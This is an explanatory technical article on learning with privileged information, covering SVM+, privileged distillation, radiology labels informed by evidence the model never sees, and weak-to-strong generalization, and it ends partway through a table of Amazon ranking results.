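# Learning using privileged information, and learning from a teacher whose evidence the student never sees

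## What is privileged information, and who sees it?

Privileged information is evidence that the builders of a machine-learning model have during training but that the model will not have in use. Suppose a hospital wants a program that detects pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) from a chest X-ray. The builders need thousands of old X-rays, each labeled with an answer, and the cheapest source of labels is the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. Those radiologists often also had the patient's history and earlier scans, and sometimes a biopsy result, whereas the program will have only the X-ray.

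Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, studied how this difference affects the labels, using 500 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public collection of chest films. Five radiologists had labeled each film without the report or the patient's records, and another radiologist had labeled the same cases from the summary section of the report, without the film. One report mentions "decreased pulmonary edema". The radiologist who read it marked edema as present, while most of the five who saw the film marked it as absent. The word "decreased" explains the disagreement, because whoever wrote the report was comparing the film with an earlier one. In 49 of the 500 studies, edema was present according to the report but absent according to the film, which Jain and colleagues attribute partly to diagnoses that doctors had carried forward from earlier scans.

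There is still a gap between the findings in a report and those radiologists see in the film alone. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues had radiologists label 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals twice, once from the film alone and once from the report alone. Of the 618 findings that were positive in the report labels, 245 (40%) were negative in the film labels. Of the 794 that were positive in the film labels, 469 were negative in the report labels. The radiologist who settled disagreements between the film readers traced many of the mismatches to missing clinical history. Missing history cannot explain all of them, because doctors also leave findings they can see out of their reports. Jain and colleagues give the example of enlarged hearts in intensive-care films, which often go unmentioned unless something has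 changed.

Neither comparison shows who was right, because a label is right or wrong only relative to a question. The doctor with last week's film is probably the better judge of whether the patient has edema, but last week's film can only make it harder to judge whether this film shows edema. It therefore helps to specify the question before discussing mistakes.

### The basic terms

In this section, x is the ordinary input, here the X-ray, and z is the privileged information, here the earlier scans or the biopsy. The truth, y, is the correct answer to whichever question the builders chose. The label in the training data is t, which may not match y. Much of the literature uses one letter for both y and t, which is harmless as long as the labels are right.

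The *student* is the model being trained, which has to predict from x alone. The *teacher* is whoever or whatever supplies t, such as a radiologist, a laboratory instrument or another model. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the student's internal numbers until its predictions on a set of examples come close to their labels. *Test time* is the period after training, when the student gets a new x and must predict without a label or z.

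A *hard label* names one class, such as "edema". A *soft label* is a set of probabilities, such as 0.7 for edema and 0.3 for no edema. Soft labels carry more information per example, because a borderline film and an obvious one can get the same hard label but will get different soft ones. A student can still learn probabilities from hard labels, because it learns the average label for each kind of input. If ten thousand films look alike and 70% of them are labeled "edema", the prediction that best fits those labels under the usual training objectives is 0.7.

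Errors in the student come in two sorts. Imagine training the same student many times, each time on a fresh sample of films. For any one film the trained copies will give somewhat different answers. The spread of those answers is the *variance*, and the distance between their average and the correct average answer for such a film is the *bias*. With squared error the parts add up exactly:

expected squared error at x = bias² + variance + the spread in y that x leaves open

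More data reduces the variance but not a bias that comes from the labels. Suppose the label is a severity score from 0 to 10. If radiologists score a certain kind of film too high as often as too low, and by as much, their errors cancel out over enough films. But if they score every patient with a visible pacemaker two points too high, the student learns to add two points for a pacemaker, and training on more films scored this way only brings the learned adjustment closer to two points.

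### Three ways to use the extra evidence

Vladimir Vapnik proposed the original setting in 2006. Ordinary supervised learning uses training pairs (x, y), while Vapnik's setting uses triplets (x, z, y), where z is extra evidence. The goal in both is to find the function of x alone that makes the fewest mistakes. Vapnik first called the extra evidence "hidden", and the term became "privileged" in *A new learning paradigm*. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) described the setting more fully in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. One of their examples is a classifier for biopsy images, where z is the pathologist's written description of each training image. Another is a rule that predicts the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand. In that case, z can include complications during the operation and symptoms in the weeks after it, taken from old records.

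In this setting the learning algorithm itself uses z. The best-known method, SVM+, uses it to estimate how hard each training example is. The labels are treated as correct and come from the same source as the answers the student is tested against, so t and y are the same.

*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined Vapnik's idea with distillation, which means training one model on another's predictions. In this *privileged distillation*, a teacher model learns to predict y from z and then produces soft labels for the training examples. The student learns to match those soft labels from x, usually with the true labels mixed in. The teacher may also take x and z together, as in the product-ranking systems studied in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022). In those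 systems, z can be whether a shopper clicked on an item. Clicks strongly predict purchases, but a live system has to choose which items to show before anyone clicks.

Developers of language models have adopted the same scheme. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026), some distill a fixed privileged teacher into a model fit for release, and others improve the two models together.

The hospital's case fits neither description. The radiologist looked at the earlier film and wrote down a conclusion, but no algorithm ever received the film. We can call this *labeler-only evidence*, meaning privileged information that reaches the student only through the labels. Nobody has z at test time in any of the three arrangements, which differ in what happens before then.

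| Arrangement | Who has z during training | What the student learns from | Can the algorithm relate a label to z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik's setting | The learning algorithm | x and y, with z guiding the fit | Yes |
| Privileged distillation | A teacher model | x and the teacher's soft labels t, usually with y as well | Yes, while it trains the teacher |
| Labeler-only evidence | Only the labeler | x and t | No |

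The right-hand column matters most, because evidence that only the labeler sees reverses Vapnik's setting, in which the algorithm has z and can use it to make sense of odd labels. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment with a lazy annotator who labels at random. Random labels harm a student, but if z includes who gave each label, the algorithm can learn that this annotator's labels are worthless and discount them. In the paper's simulation of such an annotator, a classifier built on features learned with z matched the ideal classifier 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for one built on features learned without z.

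When the labeler has z but the algorithm doesn't, the algorithm can no longer use z to explain the labels, and z may be what made them wrong. If the hospital had kept the earlier films with the data, the algorithm could have learned that an "edema" label on a clear-looking film tends to go with edema the week before, but without those films the label contradicts the image.

Models that write radiology reports show the effect clearly. Radiologists write "unchanged" or "stable" because they have a previous scan to compare with. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that a model trained on their reports without the previous scans learns to write such comparisons too. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the generated reports referred to earlier studies that the model had never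 received. When the researchers deleted such sentences from the training reports and trained again, the false references fell by 99.8%, though a score for clinical accuracy also fell by 4.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that the false references came from the labels.

Labels can be better when the labeler has evidence that the student never sees. For *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, radiologists marked tumors on X-rays of patients whose lung cancer a pathologist had already confirmed. *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography* reports that detection improves when the labels on the X-rays draw on CT scans. A CT scan can show a nodule that a doctor would miss on the X-ray, and if the X-ray contains a faint trace of that nodule, the student may learn to recognize it.

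### When evidence counts as privileged

Not everything that is missing at test time deserves the name. Yang and colleagues take over a condition from Collier and colleagues and make it the definition. A feature z that is available only in training is *privileged* if

I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z) > 0

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. I(y; z | x) is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which z reduces the uncertainty about y for someone who already has x. So z is privileged if it would still help predict the answer after the ordinary input has been fully used. Suppose the probability of edema is 50% given a film, and the earlier scan moves it to 90% or 10%, each half the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the scan adds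 about 0.53 bits of information. A scan that only repeated what the film already shows would add none.

Yang and colleagues note that the definition allows z to be independent of x. In that case, no student could reconstruct any part of z from its own input.

Whether z meets the condition also depends on what y stands for. Collier and colleagues apply the condition to the labels in the dataset, so an annotator's identity qualifies even though it has no bearing on what is in the picture. In the notation used here, I(t; z | x) is then above zero, but I(y; z | x) need not be. An earlier scan may inform a radiologist about y or only influence her t, and in practice it probably does some of each.

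A positive value also does not guarantee that the student gains anything. The student predicts from x alone, so the best it can do is give the true probability of edema for a film of that kind. With unlimited correct labels, a flexible enough student would learn that probability without z. The extra evidence is therefore useful mainly if it lets the student learn from fewer examples or provides better labels than the builders could otherwise obtain.

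Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, make a related distinction. The *potential* of privileged information is the gain for a predictor that could keep using z, and its *realization* is the gain that remains once z is unavailable. A large potential does not guarantee any realization. They also observe that each existing guarantee covers a particular algorithm or setting, and that there is still no general account of how and when z helps.

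### Weak teachers and strong students

A neighboring line of research leaves z out and makes the teacher weak instead. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models at OpenAI on a task, let them label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger student usually did better than its teacher, and this is what they call *weak-to-strong generalization*. Their measure of it is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

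PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. They usually recovered closer to a tenth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

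A student that reproduced all of its teacher's labels would get the same score as the teacher, so its PGR would be zero. To beat the teacher, it has to answer differently where the teacher is wrong, so it matters a great deal whether it can predict the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a student may well copy systematic errors that are easy to learn, and they expect that plain training on weak labels would lead to perfect imitation given infinite data.

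That expectation depends on the weak teacher in their experiments working from the same x as the student. Its mistakes are therefore a function of x, and a capable student could in principle learn them all. But a radiologist with an old scan beside her makes some mistakes that depend on z. When nothing in the film reveals z, the student cannot predict those mistakes, however many of her labels it trains on.

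Any teacher with evidence z that the student never sees raises two questions. How much of what the teacher gets right because of z can a student with only x learn? And when z misleads the teacher, does the student learn those mistakes too, or do they average out?

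## How does Vapnik's method use privileged information, and does it help?

Vapnik's 2006 proposal, an afterword to a new edition of his book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, also suggested an algorithm, now called SVM+. In 2009, Vapnik and Akshay Vashist discussed the approach in detail in *A new learning paradigm*.

Vapnik and Izmailov wanted machines to learn from fewer examples. They start from the common belief that people need far fewer examples than machines do, and they suggest that this is because teachers give explanations and comparisons along with the answers. Unlimited correct labels would make z unnecessary, so the value of SVM+ depends on how much z reduces the number of examples needed.

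### From the support vector machine to SVM+

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for answering yes-or-no questions. The label y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. An SVM computes a score w · x + b for each input x, where w holds one weight for each feature of x and b is a constant. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no, so the inputs that score zero form the boundary between them.

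If one boundary gets every training example right, usually many do. The SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. It requires y(w · x + b) to be at least 1 for every example, which keeps the examples out of the strip between the scores −1 and +1. That strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the SVM makes it as wide as possible by minimizing ‖w‖.

Real data seldom separate this cleanly, so the SVM gives each example i a *slack* ξᵢ, the amount by which its score may fall short of the requirement. An example that meets the requirement needs no slack. One that is inside the strip but on the correct side needs a slack between 0 and 1, and a misclassified one needs more than 1. The full problem is then:

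minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to y_i(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The number C sets the penalty for slack. With a high C, the SVM gets more training examples right, but its strip is narrower.

An ordinary SVM chooses each slack separately. SVM+ computes them all from the privileged information with a single formula, ξᵢ = v · zᵢ + a, and learns v and a at the same time as w and b:

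minimize ½‖w‖² + ½γ‖v‖² + C Σ (v · zᵢ + a)

subject to y_i(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (v · zᵢ + a) and v · zᵢ + a ≥ 0 for every i

The first term again widens the strip. The second, weighted by γ, keeps the slack formula simple, and the third penalizes the total slack. The first constraint links the two halves of the problem by letting each example miss its target by at most the slack computed from its privileged information. The last constraint rules out negative slack.

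Suppose x is a biopsy image and z counts the expressions of doubt in the pathologist's description. If training sets v to 0.4 and a to 0, an image whose description has three such expressions gets a slack of 1.2, so the classifier may put it slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. An image with a confident description gets no slack, so the classifier has to get it right by the full margin. Two images with equally doubtful descriptions get the same slack, however different they look. After training, v and a are no longer needed, and the student is just w · x + b.

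Both methods can also use richer features computed from x and z, which allows curved boundaries. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the 2009 paper, counts four settings to tune for SVM+ and two for an SVM. He also notes that the possible SVM+ solutions include the ordinary SVM solution, which SVM+ approaches as γ shrinks to zero, so in principle SVM+ can reject privileged information that does not help.

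### Why knowing the slacks would speed up learning

The case for SVM+ rests on a gap between two error bounds. Let n be the number of training examples and h the *VC dimension* of the rules under consideration, meaning the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the rules are. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the standard guarantees are:

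- if some rule fits the training data perfectly: error ≤ h/n
- if none does: error ≤ training error + √(h/n)

Vapnik and Izmailov calculate that reaching the same bound takes 320 examples at the faster rate and 100,000 at the slower one.

Their explanation is a count of unknowns. On separable data an SVM estimates only the weights, but on other data it estimates the weights and also n slacks, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Collecting another example adds another slack. Vapnik and Izmailov call this explanation a guess, and they test it by imagining an oracle that tells the learner the true slacks, those of the best rule in the class. The learner then only has to find the smallest w that satisfies

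y_i(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰ for every i

where ξᵢ⁰ is the slack the oracle supplied. The best rule meets all of these constraints by definition, so the problem has a solution without violations, just as separable data would. The bound becomes:

error ≤ P(ξ⁰ > 1) + h/n

The first term is the error rate of the best rule, which neither more data nor the oracle can remove. Only the excess over that rate shrinks as 1/n.

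No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ has to learn them from z. This is a second learning problem with its own VC dimension, h_z. Vapnik and Izmailov's bound for this kind of learner has a fast term, (h + h_z)/n, but it also includes the probability that the learned slack function permits a mistake. In standard situations, that probability converges to its best value only at the rate √(h_z/n).

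So the slow rate usually comes back, with h_z in place of h. This can still help a lot. If h is 100 and h_z is 4, the slow term is a fifth of what it would have been, the same reduction as from 25 times as many examples. But a full 1/n rate needs more than a simple slack function. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, give conditions on the slack functions under which learning becomes much faster. Vapnik and Izmailov likewise say that the rate can beat 1/√n for special kinds of privileged information, which they leave to the teacher's skill to find.

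This argument also implies that z helps SVM+ only if it predicts which examples are hard for the best rule on x. A later scan may settle whether a patient had edema without indicating that the original film was misleading. That scan reduces the uncertainty about y, so it passes the previous section's test for privileged information, but it may still predict slack poorly.

### The early experiments

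Gavrilov summarizes Vapnik and Vashist's tests of the method with three kinds of privileged information. In one task, the student placed proteins in a hierarchy of evolutionary families using their amino-acid sequences. The privileged information, z, was each training protein's three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to obtain. Human experts had built the hierarchy from those structures, so z was close to the source of the labels. In another task, the student predicted whether a time series would rise or fall, and z was the series' later movement.

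In the best-known experiment, the student had to tell a handwritten 5 from an 8 in images of only 10 by 10 pixels. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training image, and the researchers translated the descriptions into 21 numerical features. These included "two-part-ness" on a scale from 0 to 5, stability from 0 to 3 and aggressiveness from 0 to 2. The experiment is appealing because the extra information came from the expert's impressions of the digits rather than from new measurements. Vapnik saw this as a way to bring "elements of an exact science and humanities" together in machine learning.

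### Transferring knowledge from z to x

In 2015 Vapnik and Izmailov added a different way to use z, called *knowledge transfer*. It first trains a classifier on z alone, where a good rule may be much simpler than any rule on x. For example, a rule over a pathologist's words is simpler than one over pixels, because the words are made for describing cancer while pixels can depict anything. The method then breaks the rule on z into a few parts and, for each part, fits a regression that predicts its value from x. The student is a classifier built on these predictions, which it can compute without z.

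Ideally, each part is easier to learn from x than the whole rule. But if the rule on z is a simple weighted sum, it has only one part, and predicting that part from x is generally as hard as the original problem, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement.

Knowledge transfer passes on only what can be predicted about z from x, because the regressions learn the average value of each part of z for a given x. If x contains no information about some part, the regression returns the same number for every input and the student gains nothing from that part.

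Vapnik and Izmailov tested a simple version, which predicts the privileged features directly, on aerial video. The task was to decide whether a snapshot of terrain contained a target. The ordinary input was 15 features from a low-resolution camera that covers ground quickly, and the privileged information was 116 features from a high-resolution camera with a narrow view, available only in training. They predicted each of the 116 features from the 15, then trained an SVM on the 15 ordinary features and the 116 predicted ones. They compared it with an SVM trained on only the 15 ordinary features and with one that kept the 116 real privileged features at test time. They ran each method on 50 random training sets at each of five sizes, from 64 to 192 examples.

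At 192 examples, knowledge transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error between the ordinary SVM and the privileged one. Even at its best, knowledge transfer had twice the error rate of the privileged SVM, so the ordinary SVM made a little over four times as many errors as the privileged one. Vapnik and Izmailov think that better regressions could narrow the remaining gap, but some of it may be permanent, since high-resolution images contain details that low-resolution ones lack.

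This is a substantial gain on one dataset. The benefit grew with the size of the training set, perhaps because the regressions also need data. The experiment did not include a student with 116 extra features predicted from x but unrelated to the high-resolution camera, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the camera and how much from giving the SVM a richer set of functions of x.

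### Does the help come from the privileged information?

The same doubt applies to SVM+, and a theoretical result strengthens it. A *weighted SVM* is an ordinary SVM, with no privileged information, in which each example has its own slack penalty, so that C Σ ξᵢ becomes Σ cᵢξᵢ. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, proved that for every SVM+ solution, some set of weights makes a weighted SVM find the same classifier. So z only changes how much each training example counts in SVM+.

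Some weighted SVM solutions cannot be obtained with SVM+. Lapin, Hein and Schiele show that in any SVM+ solution the weighted average of the training losses must be at least as large as the plain average, so hard examples count at least as much as they would under equal weights. Their counterexample has three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, with labels +1, −1 and +1 and weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM classifies the first two points correctly and misclassifies the third, whose loss is 4. The weighted average loss is 2 × 4/12, or about 0.67, which is less than the plain average of 4/3, or about 1.33, so no choice of privileged features, C and γ can lead SVM+ to this classifier.

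This matters when labels are wrong. If a radiologist mislabeled the third point, it should get little weight, but here SVM+ cannot do that. Lapin, Hein and Schiele illustrate the danger for an ordinary SVM with two clusters of points that a straight line separates easily. Two extreme outliers in the training data shift the boundary so far that the SVM performs near chance, and setting their weights to zero restores a nearly perfect classifier. The restriction on SVM+ often does no harm in practice, because with enough easy examples the method can lower the weights of those examples instead and still satisfy the inequality. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the learner can use privileged information to identify which examples to discount. Later methods use z to model label errors more directly.

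This does not make weighted SVMs better in general, because someone has to supply the weights. In an idealized test, Lapin, Hein and Schiele learned the weights from a large extra set of labeled examples, and the weighted SVM then beat both the SVM and SVM+. But anyone with that many extra labeled examples could train on them directly. Lapin, Hein and Schiele consider SVM+ a reasonable choice for anyone who has privileged features.

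If z works only by changing the weights, a tuned SVM+ could beat an SVM without learning anything from the content of z, because almost any z changes the weights somehow. Replacing z with random numbers tests this. *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* (Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla, 2014) found that SVM+ with real privileged information gave results similar to those of an ordinary SVM, or to those of SVM+ with random features. This is the most direct evidence against the method, because it concerns what z contributes and not just whether SVM+ scores well. It doesn't rule out a gain where z tracks difficulty, but it makes a win over an ordinary SVM weak evidence by itself that the content of z helped. Re-runs of newer methods, covered in the next section, raise the same problem.

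### When the privileged information is rich

The guarantees are also limited. Pechyony and Vapnik's theory concerns *privileged ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means choosing the rule with the lowest loss on the training data. In the simplest version of privileged ERM, the learner chooses a rule on x together with a function of z that marks some training examples to ignore. It chooses them to minimize the number of examples that the rule gets wrong or the function marks.

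Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of this combined problem is the sum of the dimensions of its two parts. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in the proof and built a counterexample with three training examples and two classes of functions, each of dimension 1. Each class can produce only four of the eight possible patterns of zeros and ones on the three examples, but combinations of one function from each class produce all eight. The combined dimension is therefore 3, not 2 as claimed. Sharoni and Sabato also proved a corrected upper bound of about 13.77(h + h_z + 1). The combined dimension still grows roughly in proportion to h + h_z, so the correction mainly changes the constants.

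Their main result does more damage. Since ignoring an example costs as much as getting it wrong, privileged ERM can never achieve a lower training total than ordinary ERM. Any advantage has to come from faster convergence, and the learner also has to work out from limited data which examples to ignore. When Sharoni and Sabato compare the error bounds for the two methods, the privileged one can match or beat the ordinary one only if

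h_z ≤ 2.25h + o(1)

where o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as the dimensions or the sample grow. If the functions of z are much more flexible than the rules on x, the guarantee of an improvement disappears. This covers many of the cases in which people would most like to use privileged information, such as training with high-resolution images for a device that will only have low-resolution ones.

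The result is a worst-case comparison of guarantees, so a rich z may still help on a particular problem. It covers only this way of using z, so it does not contradict the aerial-video experiment, which used knowledge transfer. It also assumes the learner can minimize its number of mistakes, which is often computationally infeasible. Practical methods such as the SVM minimize a substitute loss instead, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that z might help these methods by identifying outliers that would distort that loss.

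### Estimating the value of z before using it

The bounds so far belong to particular algorithms. Bokov and colleagues instead ask how much a given z could be worth to any learner, and they use the PAC-Bayesian approach, which gives guarantees for a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. The learner fixes a distribution π before seeing the data and moves to a distribution ρ afterwards. Their starting point is a bound due to Olivier Catoni, which holds with probability at least 1 − ε for losses between 0 and 1:

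true risk ≤ Φ⁻¹( training risk + [KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε)] / λ )

Risk here means average loss. KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the learner has moved from its starting distribution, and λ sets how much weight the data get relative to that distance. Φ⁻¹ is a fixed increasing function, so a smaller quantity inside the brackets gives a tighter bound.

For a given λ, one distribution makes the bound as tight as possible. It multiplies the starting weight of each predictor by e^(−λr), where r is the predictor's training risk, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With this choice the bound depends on the data only through the average of e^(−λr) under π. Bokov and colleagues compute that average for predictors that use x alone and for predictors that use x and z, and take the difference of the logarithms:

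G = log E[e^(−λr)] with z − log E[e^(−λr)] without z

If G is positive, the predictor that keeps z has the tighter bound, but some of that advantage may be lost when z is removed. Let D be the rise in average training risk when a fixed procedure converts the predictors that use z into predictors that use only x, for instance by averaging over the likely values of z. If G > λD, the converted predictors still have a tighter bound than the ones that never had z. The builders can estimate G and D from training data before committing to a model.

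A tighter upper bound does not prove a lower error, and Bokov and colleagues give a stricter condition for a lower error. They also compared G with actual gains in two small experiments. In the first, a model had to estimate a mixture of two overlapping clusters from 8 points, and z revealed which cluster each point came from. G and the gain in test log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.911 across different degrees of overlap, with 14 datasets for each. In the second, 50 points lay around a circular boundary, labels near the boundary were corrupted, and z was a noisy measurement of each point's distance from the boundary. As the noise in z increased, G and the gain in test accuracy fell toward zero together.

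The second experiment degrades z step by step, and the benefit disappears with it, which is the kind of check SVM+ needed. But both experiments are toy problems with unbounded log losses, so Catoni's bound does not formally apply. In both, the model's parameters carry over unchanged when z is removed, which makes the conversion to a student unusually easy. Computing G for a large model may also be difficult.

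## What can a teacher with extra evidence pass on through its labels?

SVM+ does not change the labels, whereas privileged distillation trains the student on a teacher model's soft labels. This section leaves out teachers whose evidence misleads them, because the student's possible gain is easiest to see when the teacher is right on average.

### Averaging over the evidence

Write E[y | x, z] for the average of y among all cases that share the same x and z. If y is 1 for edema and 0 for no edema, this average is the probability of edema given both the film and the earlier scan. Suppose the teacher knows this probability exactly and uses it as the soft label. The student cannot see z, so films that look alike to it come with different labels, and it learns their average:

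E[ E[y | x, z] | x ] = E[y | x]

This is the law of iterated expectations. The right-hand side is the probability of edema given the film alone, which the student would also learn from unlimited correct hard labels. In the earlier example, the old scan moves the probability of edema from 50% to either 90% or 10%, so the teacher's labels are 0.9 and 0.1. The student learns 0.5, which is the correct answer for anyone who has only the film.

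The soft labels reach the same target with less scatter. The variance of the hard labels splits into two parts:

Var(y | x) = Var(E[y | x, z] | x) + E[Var(y | x, z) | x]

The first part is the variance of the soft labels. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when z is known, and it affects only the hard labels. In the example, the hard labels have a variance of 0.25 and the soft labels 0.16, so 64 soft labels estimate the average for such films as precisely as 100 hard ones.

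If the old scan settled the diagnosis completely, the soft labels would be 1 and 0, the same as the hard labels, and the student would need just as many labels. If the scan were irrelevant, a perfect teacher would label every such film 0.5, and a single label would be enough. But that teacher could only give 0.5 if it already knew E[y | x], which is what the student is trying to learn. The benefit of soft labels therefore depends on how the teacher learned what it knows.

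The student is still limited to the best prediction from x, so on these films the teacher can be right 90% of the time and the student only 50%. *PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model has to write a string of identical bits. The teacher sees a random bit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. The student doesn't see that bit, so the teacher's labels look to it like coin flips, which is how it was already guessing.

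### Two kinds of privileged teacher

Lopez-Paz and colleagues call their method *generalized distillation*. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher f on the pairs (z, y).
2. Compute a soft label sᵢ = softmax(f(zᵢ)/T) for each training example. Softmax turns the teacher's scores into probabilities.
3. Train the student g on x by minimizing (1/n) Σ [ (1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, g(xᵢ)) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, g(xᵢ)) ].

The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which is high when the student assigns low probability to the answer in the label. The imitation parameter λ sets how much the student learns from the teacher, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only from the teacher). A temperature T above 1 makes the soft labels less extreme, so small differences between unlikely classes have more effect on the student's training.

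Changing the temperature also changes the average label. At T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 stays the same. If half of a group of similar films should get 0.9 and half 0.5, the correct average is 0.7, but the student trains toward 0.625.

This teacher never sees x, so it estimates E[y | z], and the averaging argument no longer guarantees the right target. The target is still right if x adds no information to z, for example when z is a sharp image and x is a blurred copy of it. But if z is unrelated to x, the teacher's average label is the same for every x, and the student learns nothing from the labels.

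*Privileged features distillation*, which a 2020 paper on product recommendations at the shopping site Taobao introduced, avoids this problem by giving the teacher both x and z. In the version that Yang and colleagues study, the teacher trains on n examples with true labels. It then writes soft labels for those examples and for another m examples that have x and z but no true label. The student minimizes

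α · Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the n labeled examples + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(g(x), teacher(x, z)) over all n + m

The extra m examples may look like a minor convenience, but in Yang and colleagues' theory the whole gain depends on them.

### Why the unlabeled examples matter

The theory covers a linear case. The label is

y = w · x + v · z + noise

where x has d features, z is independent of x, all features are standard normal and the noise has variance σ². The best prediction from x alone is w · x, so the student has to learn the weights w. From its point of view v · z is also noise, with a variance of ‖v‖², the sum of the squared entries of v. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the expected squared error in the learned weights. Its leading terms are:

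- ordinary regression on the labeled examples: d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/n
- privileged features distillation: dσ²/n + d‖v‖²/(n + m)

Suppose d = 10, σ² = 225 and ‖v‖² = 385, with 100 labeled examples and 900 unlabeled ones. Ordinary regression has an error of 10 × 610/100 = 61, while distillation has an error of 22.5 + 3.85 = 26.35.

The teacher has z, so it can separate the effect of z from that of x and estimate w more accurately. Its soft labels still vary with z, which the student cannot see, but the student can average out that variation over 1,000 examples instead of 100. The labels therefore help the student even though nothing in x predicts z.

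Without unlabeled examples, m is 0, the distillation error becomes 22.5 + 38.5 = 61, and the gain disappears. With least-squares regression, the student is then identical to one trained on the raw labels. The teacher's residuals on its own training examples are uncorrelated with every feature of x, so replacing y with the teacher's predictions does not change the regression on x. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, calculate that distillation slightly increases the error in this case, but their calculation omits a term of the same order as the increase.

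In this model, the gain requires both z and unlabeled examples. Without z, the teacher would learn the weights of the ordinary regression on x, and a student trained on its predictions would get the same weights back, however many examples the teacher labeled.

The soft labels discussed earlier reduced the variance without any unlabeled data because their teacher already had the right probabilities. In the linear model, a teacher given w and v from the start would produce labels without the σ² noise, and 100 of them would reduce the student's error to 10 × 385/100 = 38.5. But a teacher trained on the same 100 labels has also fitted their noise. A radiologist who trained on thousands of other patients is more like the teacher given w and v, so her labels could help a student even without a pool of unlabeled films.

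### Tests on search results

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of search queries, Yahoo, Istella and Web30k, in which each query comes with documents to rank. They chose the features that correlated best with the label to serve as z, for example 200 of the 700 features on Yahoo, and gave the student the rest. They also made positive labels rare. Even a document with the highest relevance score had only about a 4% chance of a positive label, and about 356 of Yahoo's 14,477 training queries had any positive document. The other queries counted as unlabeled.

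The measure, NDCG@8, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for placing positive documents near the top of the first eight results. These are the students' test scores:

| What the teacher sees | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| x only | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| z only | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| x and z | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

A teacher with both x and z improved the Yahoo score by 9.5%. A teacher with only x, using the same unlabeled queries, improved it by 1%, so most of the gain came from z. This result fits the linear theory, although the models were neural networks.

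The teacher given only z lowered the student's score by 15% on Web30k. That teacher itself scored 0.174, well below a student trained without a teacher. On Yahoo, where z alone predicted the label well, the same method did nearly as well as the full method. With a different training loss, which compares documents in pairs, it matched the full method on Yahoo but again lowered the student's score on the other two collections.

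For every method, Yang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the one that scored best on the test set. This inflates all the scores a little, but it also means that stopping too early was not why the student with no teacher lost. On Yahoo and Web30k, its score got worse in the later epochs.

The gain depends more on how the experiment treats queries without positive labels. When Yang and colleagues also trained the student on the negative labels of those queries, its Yahoo score over the first 16 results fell from 0.592 to 0.547, below the 0.557 of the student with no teacher, which had trained only on queries with positives. The advantage over a teacher with only x was also larger when positive labels were scarcer. These conditions favor distillation, but they are realistic for a shop, where most searches end without a purchase.

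Instead of training a student, one could run the teacher with a typical value filled in for z. In the linear model this would work slightly better than distillation, but on Yahoo the teacher scored only 0.357 with the average value of each privileged feature filled in. A neural network's output for the average z is generally not the average of its outputs over z. Provodin and colleagues point out that computing the correct average directly is impractical because nobody knows how z is distributed for a given x. Distillation avoids this problem by having the student average over real examples.

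### The best-informed teacher need not be the best one

Yang and colleagues also used search logs from Amazon. The student had the text of the query and the product title, and had to rank the products by how likely the shopper was to buy them. They trained teachers with different kinds of privileged information and scored everything relative to a model with no teacher:

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student |
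|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
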